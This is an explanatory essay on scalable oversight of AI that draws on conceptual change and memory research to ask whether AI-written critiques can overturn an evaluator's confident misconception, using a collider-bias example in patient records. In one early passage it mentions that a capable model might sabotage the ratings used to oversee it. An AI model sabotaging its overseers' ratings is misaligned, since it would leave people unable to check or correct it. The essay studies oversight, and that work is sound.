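# Can explanation overturn an evaluator's confident misconception? Conceptual change research and the oversight of AI

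## What it takes to confirm a flaw that contradicts a belief

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for unaided people to judge. Conceptual change research, an older field from education and psychology, studies how people replace a wrong idea with a better one. Both fields are relevant when a person checks an AI's work and it contains a mistake that the person would also have made because of a settled belief. Someone, often another AI, can explain the mistake in writing. For about four decades, education and memory researchers have studied whether such explanations correct the belief, mostly with young people learning natural science, and they disagree.

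### Why people judge AI work, and what a critique adds

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems and to find out how good they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. If a rater misses a flaw, training will favour answers with the same flaw. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect people to stay involved even where AI raters become more accurate than human ones, because somebody has to check the AI raters and a capable enough model might sabotage the ratings.

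An evaluator, also called an overseer or a judge, is the person who judges a piece of work. A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with the work, meant to save the evaluator from searching for the flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. People who were given these critiques while looking for flaws found about 50% more than people working without help. In one example from their data, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this in seconds, because the story ends with the name of the game. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the work, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

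The mistake about the video game is a slip, which anyone can see after looking in the right place. A deep flaw is an error that people can't see, however long they look, unless they understand a difficult idea.

Critiques help unevenly even on ordinary exam questions. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 annotators maths and English questions that AI models mostly handled better than they did. In maths, the annotators scored 44% alone, 69% after reading a large model's answers, and 70% after also reading that model's critiques of the answers. The corresponding scores in English were 34%, 67% and 64%. Critiques from a smaller model added more, about three points in maths and eight in English. Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers.

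Critics are also sometimes wrong, and they don't help an evaluator much if the evaluator can't tell when. Jain and colleagues asked online raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and focused on 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. It was right on about 60% of them. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly. On the sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than the 62% they scored unaided, and overall the help made no significant difference. Raters who saw only search results and quotations scored 79% where the fact-checker was right and 64% where it was wrong, so they improved on the first group without doing worse on the second. Raters can compare a quotation with a sentence, but judging whether a line of reasoning holds is harder,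 and many seem to have accepted the fact-checker's reasoning even when it was wrong. The result fits a view that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) take from earlier work in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, that AI help improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to check.

How easy a deep flaw is to check depends a great deal on what the evaluator already thinks about the subject.

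### An analysis with a deep flaw

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to check 400 patient records for a connection between two conditions, X and Y. The AI drops the patients who have neither condition, commenting that their records carry no information about either, and analyses the rest. It reports that patients without X are far more likely to have Y, so X may protect against Y.

The full records contain no such link. Half the patients have X, half have Y, and having one makes the other neither more nor less likely.

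| | Patients with Y | Patients without Y | Share with Y, all records | Share with Y, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Without X | 100 | 100 (dropped) | 50% | 100% |

The cut keeps every patient with X. Among the patients without X, it removes those who also lack Y, so all who remain have Y. The correlation goes from zero to −0.5, although nothing about the patients has changed. This effect doesn't depend on the round numbers. If Y occurs in a share *q* of all patients, independently of X, then after the cut it still occurs in a share *q* of the patients with X but in every patient without X. The false gap between the two groups is 1 − *q*, so it is larger when Y is rarer. If Y affected one patient in ten, the gap would be 90 percentage points.

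In epidemiology, a collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. Here the collider is whether a record stays in the file, because having either X or Y keeps it in. In an example from Banack (2023), height and running speed may be unrelated in the general population, but looking only at professional basketball players creates a connection between them. The short players are very likely fast, because someone both short and slow would be unlikely to have made the league.

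Suppose a second AI writes in a critique that the link between X and Y comes from the filter and that the two conditions are unrelated in the full records. The critique's usefulness depends on who reads it.

### Three states an evaluator may be in

An evaluator who knows about colliders needs only the critique's pointer to the flaw. They can find the line of code that drops the records, see that it depends on both conditions, and confirm the flaw. The critique helps them in the same way that the remark about the video game helped the reader of the summary.

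Another evaluator has never considered whether dropping records can create a link. They cannot confirm the flaw until they learn that it can, but this idea contradicts nothing they already believe. They may also accept the critique on trust. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One accepted three criticisms of the same paper as reasonable while remarking each time that they were not an expert in the analysis procedure. The criticisms may well have been correct, but this scientist's acceptance is weak evidence that they were.

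A third evaluator is confident that restricting the data, or controlling for another variable, can only reduce bias. This is a misconception, meaning a wrong belief held with confidence. The evaluator can confirm part of the critique by finding the filter in the code, but cannot accept that the filter is a fault. They think the AI took a careful step and the critic is objecting to it. To use the critique, they need conceptual change, which means reorganising their existing beliefs, whereas the evaluator who lacked the idea only had to add a new one.

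Evaluators usually have prior beliefs, as *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper mainly addresses the belief that the AI is usually right. A misconception about the subject matter is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the evaluator distrusted the AI entirely. A general misconception can also distort judgments about specific claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed. That person will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, and to doubt that it constrained an existing market. In the same way, the evaluator of the patient records would approve any number of bad filters because of one mistaken rule.

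### Telling a misconception from a lack of knowledge

A wrong answer alone does not show whether a person lacks an idea or believes the opposite. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed a method for physics teaching in which students answer a multiple-choice question and then rate how certain they are of the answer, from 0 to 5. Answers can then be sorted into four cases by whether they are right or wrong and whether certainty is high or low. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, label these cases as follows.

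| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Correct knowledge | Lucky guess |
| **Wrong answer** | Misconception | Lack of knowledge |

Before the evaluator sees any critique, one could ask them whether dropping records can create a link between two unrelated conditions. The correct answer is yes, so a firm no indicates a misconception and a hesitant no indicates a lack of knowledge. A hesitant yes can be read as a lucky guess, but *How Well Do High-Achieving Undergraduate Students Understand School Algebra?* treats low confidence as a sign of missing knowledge whether or not the answer is right. The paper's reading suits oversight better, because an evaluator who guessed yes can't confirm the critique either.

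The left-hand column is the harder one to handle for anyone running an oversight scheme. Evaluators who doubt themselves can say so, and raters in the study by Jain and colleagues had an option for that. An evaluator with a misconception has no reason to use it, because being confidently wrong feels much like being right.

The matrix is rough because somebody has to decide where high confidence begins, and moving that line moves people from one cell to another. Versteeg and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted the midpoint, "in doubt", as low. A confident wrong answer can also come from misreading the question, so they had students choose a reason for each answer and marked an answer correct only if the reason was correct too. Some researchers call any wrong idea a misconception, however confident the person is. Majidy (2024), in *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*,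 uses the word for an idea that conflicts with the accepted scientific account, excludes isolated arithmetic errors, and cautions that misconceptions and gaps in knowledge can overlap in the same student. An evaluator could easily be sure of the rule about restricting data but have only a vague understanding of everything around it.

### What the evaluator has to give up

The rule is half right, which is why sensible people believe it. Suppose old age makes both X and Y more common. The two conditions will then occur together more often than by chance, and comparing only patients of the same age removes that false link. Age is a confounder here because it influences both conditions. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to control for a confounder can cause bias, and so can controlling for a collider. Restricting the sample is a way of controlling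 for a variable.

Confounding is also often the most intuitive threat to a causal conclusion, according to *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, which warns that dealing with it does not make the conclusion safe. Professional researchers make mistakes here too. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that people often assume the way participants enter a study distorts estimates of how common something is but has little effect on associations between variables. That assumption is milder than the evaluator's rule that restriction can only help, but it would lead them to accept the same filter.

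Rerunning the analysis may not settle the matter. Suppose the evaluator takes the critique seriously enough to repeat the analysis on all 400 records, and the link vanishes. Someone who understands colliders will conclude that the filter produced the link, but someone who is sure that filtering can only remove bias can explain the same two results just as neatly by concluding that the uninformative records were hiding a real link and the AI was right to drop them. Splitting the review into small checks, as Zhang and colleagues propose for claims such as a conference schedule having no clashes, would not help much either, because the evaluator can verify that every count in the patient table is correct and still misread what the counts show together.

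So the evaluator has to replace the rule with one that depends on a variable's causal role. Analysts should generally adjust for a variable that influences both X and Y, but not for one that X and Y both influence. The evaluator also has to stop thinking of the dropped patients as uninformative, since only their records show that people without X often lack Y too. Every analysis the evaluator approved under the old rule is now open to question as well. Confirming that a summary left out a video game requires none of these changes.

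### Refutation texts

Educators' standard tool for this situation is the refutation text, which states a misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. *Debunking myths in medical education* (de Bruin, 2019) gives the usual pattern: some people think X, there is no evidence for X, and the evidence supports Y instead, with a detailed explanation of Y. Versteeg and colleagues wrote one for medical students who believe that blood slows down where a vessel narrows, as cars do when a road narrows. It states the belief, rejects it because blood, unlike traffic, does not compress, and explains that the blood speeds up because the same volume must pass through a smaller opening in the same time.

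A refutation text for the patient records could run:

Filtering data or controlling for one more variable can make a result more biased, though many people believe it can only reduce bias. A filter that depends on both X and Y can create a link between them that is absent in the full set of patients. Suppose half of patients have condition Y, whether or not they have condition X. If a filter removes the patients with neither condition, every remaining patient without X has Y, but still only half of those with X do.

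An ordinary critique would contain the last sentence and perhaps part of the second. It would leave out the opening, since a critic normally writes about the work and has little reason to mention what the reader believes. The argument for including the opening is that it brings the old belief and the correction to mind at the same time, which is called co-activation. In this view, a reader who sees only the correction may store it beside the old rule without noticing that the two conflict. Researchers disagree about how much the extra sentences add to a plain explanation.

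How much this hinders AI oversight depends on how often a flaw contradicts something the evaluator is sure of, rather than involving something they don't know, and on how well an explanation can then change their mind.

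## The case that misconceptions resist explanation

Many education researchers doubt that one explanation can do much, because people judge it using the ideas it is meant to replace. The best-known statement of this view is *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982). It drew on philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, who argued that a single contrary observation rarely makes scientists drop a central theory. Scientists drop it once it has run into a set of problems it seems unable to solve and a rival looks able to solve them.

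Posner and colleagues thought that students learn difficult science in much the same way. Sometimes a student can fit new information into existing ideas, which they call assimilation. Often the information doesn't fit, and the student has to replace or reorganise those ideas. They call this accommodation, and an evaluator with a misconception has to make the same kind of change.

### Four conditions for giving up an idea

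Posner and colleagues think that accommodation is unlikely unless four conditions hold:

1. The person is dissatisfied with the old idea, having met problems that it can't solve.
2. The new idea is intelligible, so the person can work out what the world would be like if it were true.
3. The new idea is plausible, which means that it looks able to solve the old idea's problems and fits with other things the person knows.
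4. The new idea is fruitful, because it promises to explain further things too.

A critique of the patient records could meet the second condition with a table of counts. It would probably fail the fourth condition if the critic discussed only the work under review, because the evaluator would get no hint that the new rule also explains why height and speed seem linked among basketball players.

Dissatisfaction is harder to produce. The usual method is to show people an anomaly, something they can't make sense of with their present ideas. Posner and colleagues argue that this works only on people who understand why the finding is an anomaly, think they have to reconcile it with their ideas, care about being consistent, and can see that their attempts to fit it in have failed. These requirements are close to circular, so rerunning the analysis on all 400 records may not change the evaluator's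 mind. They will see the result as evidence against their rule only if they already suspect that a filter can create a link.

Posner and colleagues interviewed physics instructors and college students who had completed a unit on special relativity, Einstein's theory that measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion. One student was sure that time passes at the same rate everywhere. After reading a derivation showing that two clocks would disagree, she compared time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets zero, and kept her belief. A tutor in the course accepted that moving rods look shorter but attributed this to perception, and thought that someone travelling with the rod had more right to say how long it really was. Both reconciled the theory with their existing beliefs about space and time. The course had included videos of two experiments, yet Posner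 and colleagues found little sign that students were aware of any anomaly.

These interviews illustrate the four conditions but do not test them. The interviewers taught nobody, so they could not compare people who met the conditions with people who did not. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (2014), diSessa, a critic of this approach, calls the evidence for such models sparse.

### Beliefs that support other beliefs

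People who hold this view accept that explanation often works on an isolated false belief. Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, reports a study of 12 eighth-grade students who between them held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulation of the blood, such as that all blood vessels have valves. After reading a text that directly contradicted these beliefs, the students corrected 71% of them. The sample is tiny, but the result matches the general opinion in the field. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, write that a text can reliably change a belief about a discrete claim, such as whether genetically modified food is safe. They add that most conceptual change researchers think more deeply embedded ideas, such as what science is, may need longer and more interactive teaching than a single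 text.

A text can also fail to correct a belief that is part of a larger picture. About half of Chi's students thought that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back, and that the heart supplies the oxygen. In fact, blood makes a separate trip to the lungs to collect oxygen. A student with the single-loop picture can read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and notice no conflict, taking it to mean that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does elsewhere. The evaluator of the patient records could treat a critique in the same way, agreeing that the filter removed 100 patients and that everyone left without X has Y, but regarding both facts as details of a careful procedure. Still, five of eight students with the single-loop picture reached the correct one after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves.

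Vosniadou (2019), in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*, traces the more stubborn misconceptions to what she calls framework theories. Before any science lessons, children form a loose but fairly coherent set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and what makes things happen, such as the assumption that objects need support. They then interpret later lessons through these assumptions. Children who think the ground is flat and are told that the earth is round may picture a pancake. Vosniadou calls such a blend a synthetic conception if the child has tried to make it consistent, and a fragmented one if not. In a study she ran with a colleague, many elementary school pupils who read the scientific explanation of day and night either ignored it or mixed it with everyday accounts to form a new misconception.

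Vosniadou's evidence comes mostly from children and the ideas they form by watching the world. But people may well learn the evaluator's rule about restricting data in statistics courses, where it is often good advice. Her account covers the rule only if the rule rests on something more basic.

In *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013), Chi distinguishes two ways of being wrong. Someone who thinks a whale is the same size as a salmon has the wrong value for a property whales do have, and can simply correct it. Someone who thinks a whale is a fish has put it in the wrong category and will draw false conclusions from the mistake, such as that whales breathe through gills.

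Chi argues that the most stubborn mistakes in physics come from treating a process as a substance. Many students, for example, think that coldness flows out of ice into water. A teacher could reply that ice contains no cold substance, but this would leave the student wondering which substance it does contain. Heat is a matter of how fast molecules move, so it isn't something an object can contain. To correct the mistake, the student has to realise that heat is a different kind of thing from a substance, and must already know something about that kind. Most children eventually learn that whales are mammals, because they are familiar with mammals, but few people know much about the kind of process that Chi thinks heat belongs to.

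Chi's examples come from science, but the evaluator's rule could be a mistake of this type. The evaluator might picture a correlation as something the records contain, like gold in gravel, which filtering can uncover or lose but never create. The claim that the filter created the link would then sound absurd to them. To accept it, they would first have to see that a correlation is a comparison between groups, so changing who belongs to the groups can change the result.

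A person can resist explanation in this way without being stubborn. In a study by Law and Ogborne that Chi describes, a student wrote a computer program based on her own ideas about motion and asked it why an apple falls. The program didn't give the answer she expected, which was gravity. She rewrote her rules several times but never questioned their underlying assumption that every motion needs something to supply a force. An evaluator could revise their opinions just as willingly and get no closer to confirming the flaw.

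Chi's claim is hard to test, however, because Chi partly defines robust misconceptions as those that rest on a category mistake. A failed explanation doesn't show that a category mistake was the cause, so a test would need a separate way to detect the mistake beforehand.

### Seven responses to contrary evidence

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected cases from the history of science, psychology experiments and classrooms in which evidence contradicted what people thought. They sorted the reactions into seven kinds, six of which protect the old theory. The table gives one of their cases for each, along with what the evaluator might do after reading the critique and seeing the results for all 400 records.

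| Response | A case from Chinn and Brewer | The evaluator of the patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | A pupil read a passage about plants making food and took from it only that milk comes from cows. | Reads the critique as a description of the filter and moves on. |
| Reject it | Students thought that a bulb uses up current. When meters on both sides gave the same reading, some said the apparatus was broken. | Decides that the critic made a mistake in the rerun. |
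| Exclude it | Children who believed that blocks balance at the middle declared unevenly weighted blocks impossible to balance. | Says that the worked example is a puzzle with invented numbers and has no bearing on hospital data. |
| Hold it in abeyance | A student with five physics courses behind him would not accept quantum mechanics and expected physicists to sort it out in time. | Can't explain the result, assumes that a statistician could do so without touching the rule, and approves the analysis. |
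| Reinterpret it | A six-year-old expected one pan of a balance to drop. When the pans stayed level, the child decided that the weights were too light. | Concludes that the extra records hid a real link. |
| Make a peripheral change | Children who learned that the earth is round decided that it was a flat disc. | Adds an exception to the rule, that a filter is harmful if it removes as much as a quarter of the records. |
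| Change the theory | In one study, over 70% of adolescents gave up a wrong theory of how objects displace water within a single session. | Asks what decides whether a record stays in the file, and objects when both conditions do. |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list of seven responses in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported the list, but Chinn and Brewer added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid.

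The peripheral change is the easiest for people running an oversight scheme to overlook. The evaluator who adds the exception will report that the critique was right, so a study that counts confirmed flaws will record a success. But the evaluator will still approve the next filter of this kind if it drops fewer records.

Rejection can be reasonable, though. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great new discovery would be right 95% of the time. AI critics also make mistakes, as Jain and colleagues found with their fact-checker. When a critique contradicts something an evaluator is sure of, it looks much the same to them whether the critic or the evaluator is wrong.

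### Whether knowledge makes people harder to move

Hiring evaluators who know more may not fully solve the problem. Danielson and colleagues, crediting Sinatra and Mason, argue that people with more background knowledge are less likely to have a misconception, but that if they do have one, their minds should be harder to change because they are more committed to it.

Chinn and Brewer's review offers two lines of evidence for the argument, one of which concerns entrenchment. A belief is entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps to explain many other things, or if it serves a personal or social goal, such as protecting one's reputation. Chinn and Brewer warn that it is circular to call a belief entrenched because it is hard to change and then use entrenchment to explain why it is hard to change. To avoid this, they created the entrenchment themselves. They had undergraduates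 read about the theory that a meteor impact killed the dinosaurs, giving some of them many pieces of evidence for it and others only one. The students who had read more evidence were less likely to abandon the theory when they met data against it. Their commitment was mild, since the experimenters had only just taught them the theory. An evaluator who has applied a rule for years, and has signed off on analyses that depended on it, has far more invested.

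The other line of evidence is that knowledge gives people reasons to dismiss what they read. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about a study that contradicted their view of whether it deters crime, and became less sure of that view. After reading criticisms of the study's methods, they were more convinced of their original view than at the start. Chinn and Brewer suspect that people who could have thought of those criticisms unaided would have rejected the study immediately. If so, people who know less can find it easier to change their minds.

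But people who know too little can't tell that the evidence contradicts them. Chinn and Brewer cite a study of electrical circuits in which people with better-developed models were more likely to revise them after seeing contrary data, apparently in part because the others lacked the distinctions needed to make sense of the data. They also note that a person can know Marxist economics thoroughly without believing it. They conclude that how hard a belief is to give up depends on how much evidence supports it and how much else the person uses it to explain.

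The commitment argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. An epidemiologist may be deeply committed to adjusting for confounders and still have all the concepts needed to see why a collider is different. The argument is more worrying for someone who has long used a rule in routine work without learning why it holds. A later section covers the evidence on how real experts respond.

### The objection that there may be no theory to overthrow

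According to diSessa, much of what people believe about the physical world does not form anything like a coherent theory. The argument so far has assumed that a person with a misconception has such a theory.

His main example is a ball thrown straight up. Once the ball has left the hand, physicists recognise only gravity acting on it. Many students describe two forces, an upward one from the hand and gravity pulling against it. They say that the upward force fades until the two balance at the top, and that gravity then takes over. In the 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey described this as a coherent theory of motion, much like one that medieval scholars held. diSessa's view, known as knowledge in pieces, is that students have hundreds or thousands of small, loosely connected ideas, which he calls p-prims (phenomenological primitives). A typical one is that more effort brings more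 result. Each idea makes certain events feel natural, and the situation affects which ideas come to mind.

If he is right, there is no single idea for the student to become dissatisfied with. There are also too many ideas for a teacher to plausibly confront and replace one at a time, so a teacher would do better to keep the useful ones and refine them. The students' upward "force", for instance, is close to what physicists call momentum.

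diSessa's *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm* analyses a high school class whose students worked out for themselves a stable and correct account of how hot and cold things reach the same temperature, using intuitive ideas that researchers had already documented. This matters because heat is one of the topics on which Chi expects people to be stuck in the wrong category. But diSessa calls the event remarkable, so it shows only that such change is possible.

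Vosniadou replies that a child who thinks more effort brings more result must already distinguish things that act from things that don't, and must know something about pushing and pulling, so the small ideas depend on a larger system. She adds that the knowledge-in-pieces view gives no guidance on intuitive ideas that don't help students learn the science. Sinatra and Broughton (2011), in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, think the two camps may be describing knowledge at different scales, and that most people have coherent ideas on some topics and fragmented ideas on others. Classroom results have not settled the dispute. diSessa admits that almost all the teaching methods inspired by conceptual change research are effective, and that none is clearly better than the rest.

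### What each account predicts about a critique

The accounts imply different outcomes for the evaluator of the patient records. If Posner and colleagues are right, one critique will seldom be enough, and the evaluator will need to see the old rule fail repeatedly. Agreement may also not last. In the relativity interviews, students who had accepted Einstein's postulates often became less committed to them as they noticed their implications. An evaluator might likewise accept that the filter is a fault, then retreat from that view on realising that the same reasoning discredits a dozen analyses they approved last year.

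Vosniadou's account suggests that evaluators will often mix the old rule with the new one, especially if the critique assumes too much prior understanding. A critic would do better to find out what the evaluator already understands and build from there, although this would be slow for someone reviewing a lot of work.

Chi's account implies that whether a critique works will depend on the type of mistake. An evaluator who has merely learned a false rule would probably drop it when a critique contradicts it. The critique may not even need to name the rule, since some of Chi's students revised false beliefs after reading only the correct information. An evaluator who thinks of correlation as something inside the data would probably keep that belief even after reading a clear and accurate refutation. A useful critique for that person would have to explain what sort of thing a correlation is,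 which few critics would think to do when their task is to report a bug.

If knowledge comes in pieces, an explanation's success should depend heavily on its wording and context. The evaluator may already understand why height and speed seem linked when we look only at professional basketball players, but fail to connect this with a line of code that drops records. A critic could then be more persuasive by pointing out the similarity than by saying that the belief is wrong.

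One could test this last difference by giving evaluators the same flaw in several forms, such as a filter in a program, a survey that only some people answered, and a statistical model with one control variable too many. An evaluator with a firm general rule should approve all of them, while one with scattered ideas should catch some and miss others. Changing the firm rule could correct the first evaluator's judgment in every case it covers, but the second would need practice with each kind of case before anyone could rely on them to confirm the flaw.

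## The case that a good explanation can overturn them

In memory experiments, people often give up a wrong answer as soon as someone shows them the right one, and they correct errors they were confident in more often than errors they were unsure of. If evaluators' beliefs behave like this, a confident misconception is a good target for a critique, and one clear critique might be enough to correct it.

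### Confident errors that people correct more often

Butterfield and Metcalfe, two psychologists at Columbia University, expected the opposite when they ran the first of these experiments, published in 2001. Most theories of memory implied that people are confident in the answers they have stored most strongly, so a confident error should make the correct answer harder to learn. The researchers asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and showed them the correct answer whenever they were wrong. Later they asked some of the questions again. This time people wrote three answers to each question and starred the one they thought was right, so the researchers could see whether the old error still came to mind.

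People corrected their confident errors most often, a pattern now called the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, give figures for this design and two new experiments. The table shows the share of errors that people corrected on the second test.

| Experiment | People | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
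|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 23 | 61% | 81% | 87% |
| 2006, first | 33 | 73% | 76% | 82% |
| 2006, second | 38 | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The confident errors had not disappeared from memory. In the 2001 data, 77% of them turned up again among the three answers, compared with 51% of the hesitant errors. But when people wrote down both the old error and the correct answer, they nearly always starred the correct one.

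### Surprise and attention

Butterfield and Metcalfe favor surprise as the explanation. Someone who is sure of an answer doesn't expect to be wrong, so they pay more attention to the correction and remember it better.

They tested this in 2006 with a second task. Students answered questions from a pool of 619, such as which rock makes up most of Devils Tower (basalt), and then saw the correct answer for a second and a half. Sometimes a faint tone sounded while the answer was on the screen, and students had to press a key if they heard it. A student absorbed in the correction should miss more tones. In the first experiment, the surer students had been of a wrong answer, the more likely they were to miss the tone (the correlation between confidence and hearing the tone was −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1). Students also did better on the second test when they had missed the tone for that question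 (a correlation of −0.31).

In the first experiment, the tone sounded more often after rare events such as confident errors, and students might have adapted to that, so the second experiment played it equally often after every kind of answer. The correlations were almost the same, −0.21 and −0.30. Students also missed more tones when they learned that a hesitant answer was right, which suggests that unexpected results held their attention whether or not they had made a mistake.

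*Predicting as a learning strategy* reviews evidence that the brain's electrical response to surprise is stronger when people learn that a confident answer was wrong, and that a stronger response is associated with remembering the correction. It also cites a study in which people remembered the colour of the correction's lettering better after confident errors, even though the colour was irrelevant.

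Surprise is probably only part of the explanation. People tend to feel confident about subjects they know something about, so they may have come across the correct answer before. Butterfield and Metcalfe accept that this familiarity contributes, but a small link between confidence and correction (0.11) remained when they adjusted for how easy each question was. They also mention unpublished data in which older people repeated their confident errors more often than young people and showed a smaller effect. Most of the evidence comes from students, and professional evaluators may be older.

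The basic result has held up, though. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), a doctoral dissertation, reproduced it even when the correct answers came after a delay, and showed that trick questions were not the cause. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) found the effect outside the laboratory. College students in an introductory horticulture course answered questions on the material, rated their confidence, saw the correct answers and took a later test. They corrected their confident errors more often than their less confident ones. Students who already knew more tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them, which fits the familiarity explanation as well as the surprise one. It is less certain how long such corrections last, as the title of *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors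 return* (2011) indicates.

These findings are encouraging for an evaluator who is usually right. In the 2001 data, 89% of people's confident answers were correct, so a confident error was rare and likely to surprise them. But the evaluator has to notice the contradiction, which is easy in a quiz because the correct answer appears in red just after the wrong one. A critique that reports only that a filter removed 100 patients won't surprise someone who thinks filtering was the careful thing to do.

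### How an explanation can outcompete a belief

Kendeou and O'Brien's 2014 Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC) describes what has to happen in a reader's mind for a text to correct a belief. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021) set out its five principles in *KReC-MD*. Two are assumptions about memory. The encoding principle is that people can't erase what they have stored in long-term memory, so an old idea can come back even after they learn it is wrong, as errors did in Butterfield and Metcalfe's second test. The passive activation principle is that reading automatically brings back stored ideas that resemble what is on the page, whether or not they help. For example, an evaluator who reads about a filter may think of their old rule about restricting data.

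The other three principles describe how the belief loses its influence. In the first, co-activation, the old idea and the correction are active in the mind at the same time. In the second, integration, the reader connects the two in memory, so that thinking of one later brings back the other. The third is competing activation. KReC treats activation, roughly how strongly an idea is present in the mind, as a limited resource. An explanation of why the correction is true connects the correct idea to many others. As these connections build up, the correct idea draws more activation and leaves less for the misconception.

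The process in KReC is less demanding than the one Posner and colleagues describe, because it doesn't require dissatisfaction with the old idea. The evaluator of the patient records can remember the old rule for life, as long as the idea of a collider comes to mind more strongly the next time a filter appears in the code.

The framework also predicts that a critique will work better if it states the misconception alongside the correction. Otherwise, the evaluator will recall the old rule only if the critique's wording happens to resemble it, and a remark about a line of code that drops records may not be close enough. But a critique that only called the rule false would bring it to mind without offering anything strong enough to compete with it.

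Experiments on reading speed support part of this account. People slow down when they reach a sentence that conflicts with what they believe, but according to Butterfuss and Kendeou, they slow down less if they have read an explanation of why the correct idea is true. When a text contains neither a refutation nor an explanation, the outcome seems to depend more on the reader. Readers who were good at suppressing automatic responses slowed down more on such texts, possibly because they were trying to resolve the conflict themselves.

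Reading speed shows how much an old idea interferes with reading, not whether the reader has changed their mind. Butterfuss and Kendeou also say that whether a refutation succeeds depends on how strong the misconception is and how credible the source seems, so KReC does not imply that every good refutation will work.

Direct tests of whether it helps to name the false claim when correcting it have had mixed results. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) describes a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the false claim. Several experiments outside the meta-analysis found that repeating the claim just before correcting it helped, and one found that stating the claim outright worked better than implying it. The experiments mostly concern news and popular myths, but they give some support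 to KReC's prediction.

### The fear that corrections backfire

For years, experts commonly told teachers, journalists and science communicators to avoid repeating a false claim when correcting it, according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*. They worried about the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the false claim. If that happened often, a critic who named an evaluator's misconception could entrench it.

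Researchers have proposed three kinds of backfire:

- Overkill: too many counterarguments make the false claim more appealing.
- Familiarity: repeating a false claim, even to deny it, makes it more familiar, and people tend to think that familiar claims are true.
- Worldview: a correction threatens people's values or identity, and they defend the belief by thinking of arguments for it.

The evidence for overkill is the weakest. Cook (2011), in *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, presented it as an established danger in debunking myths. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Skeptical Science, 2020), which Cook helped write, reports that only one study had tested the idea directly. That study found no backfire, and adding relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further.

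The main evidence for the familiarity effect is an unpublished study of a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After half an hour, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were worse than those of people who had not seen the flyer. Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated another vaccine study that had reported a backfire, this time with more reliable questionnaires and a test a week later, and did not reproduce the backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that labelling a claim false, with no explanation, substantially reduces belief in it.

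Worldview backfire became famous through a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave undergraduates mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it. In one, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. News reports turned this into a general rule that facts don't change minds. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, rejects that reading. He concludes that backfire is extremely rare and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, although the improvement often fades. Wood and Porter ran the largest test, with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues chosen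 because they seemed likely to provoke a backfire, and found no backfire on any of them.

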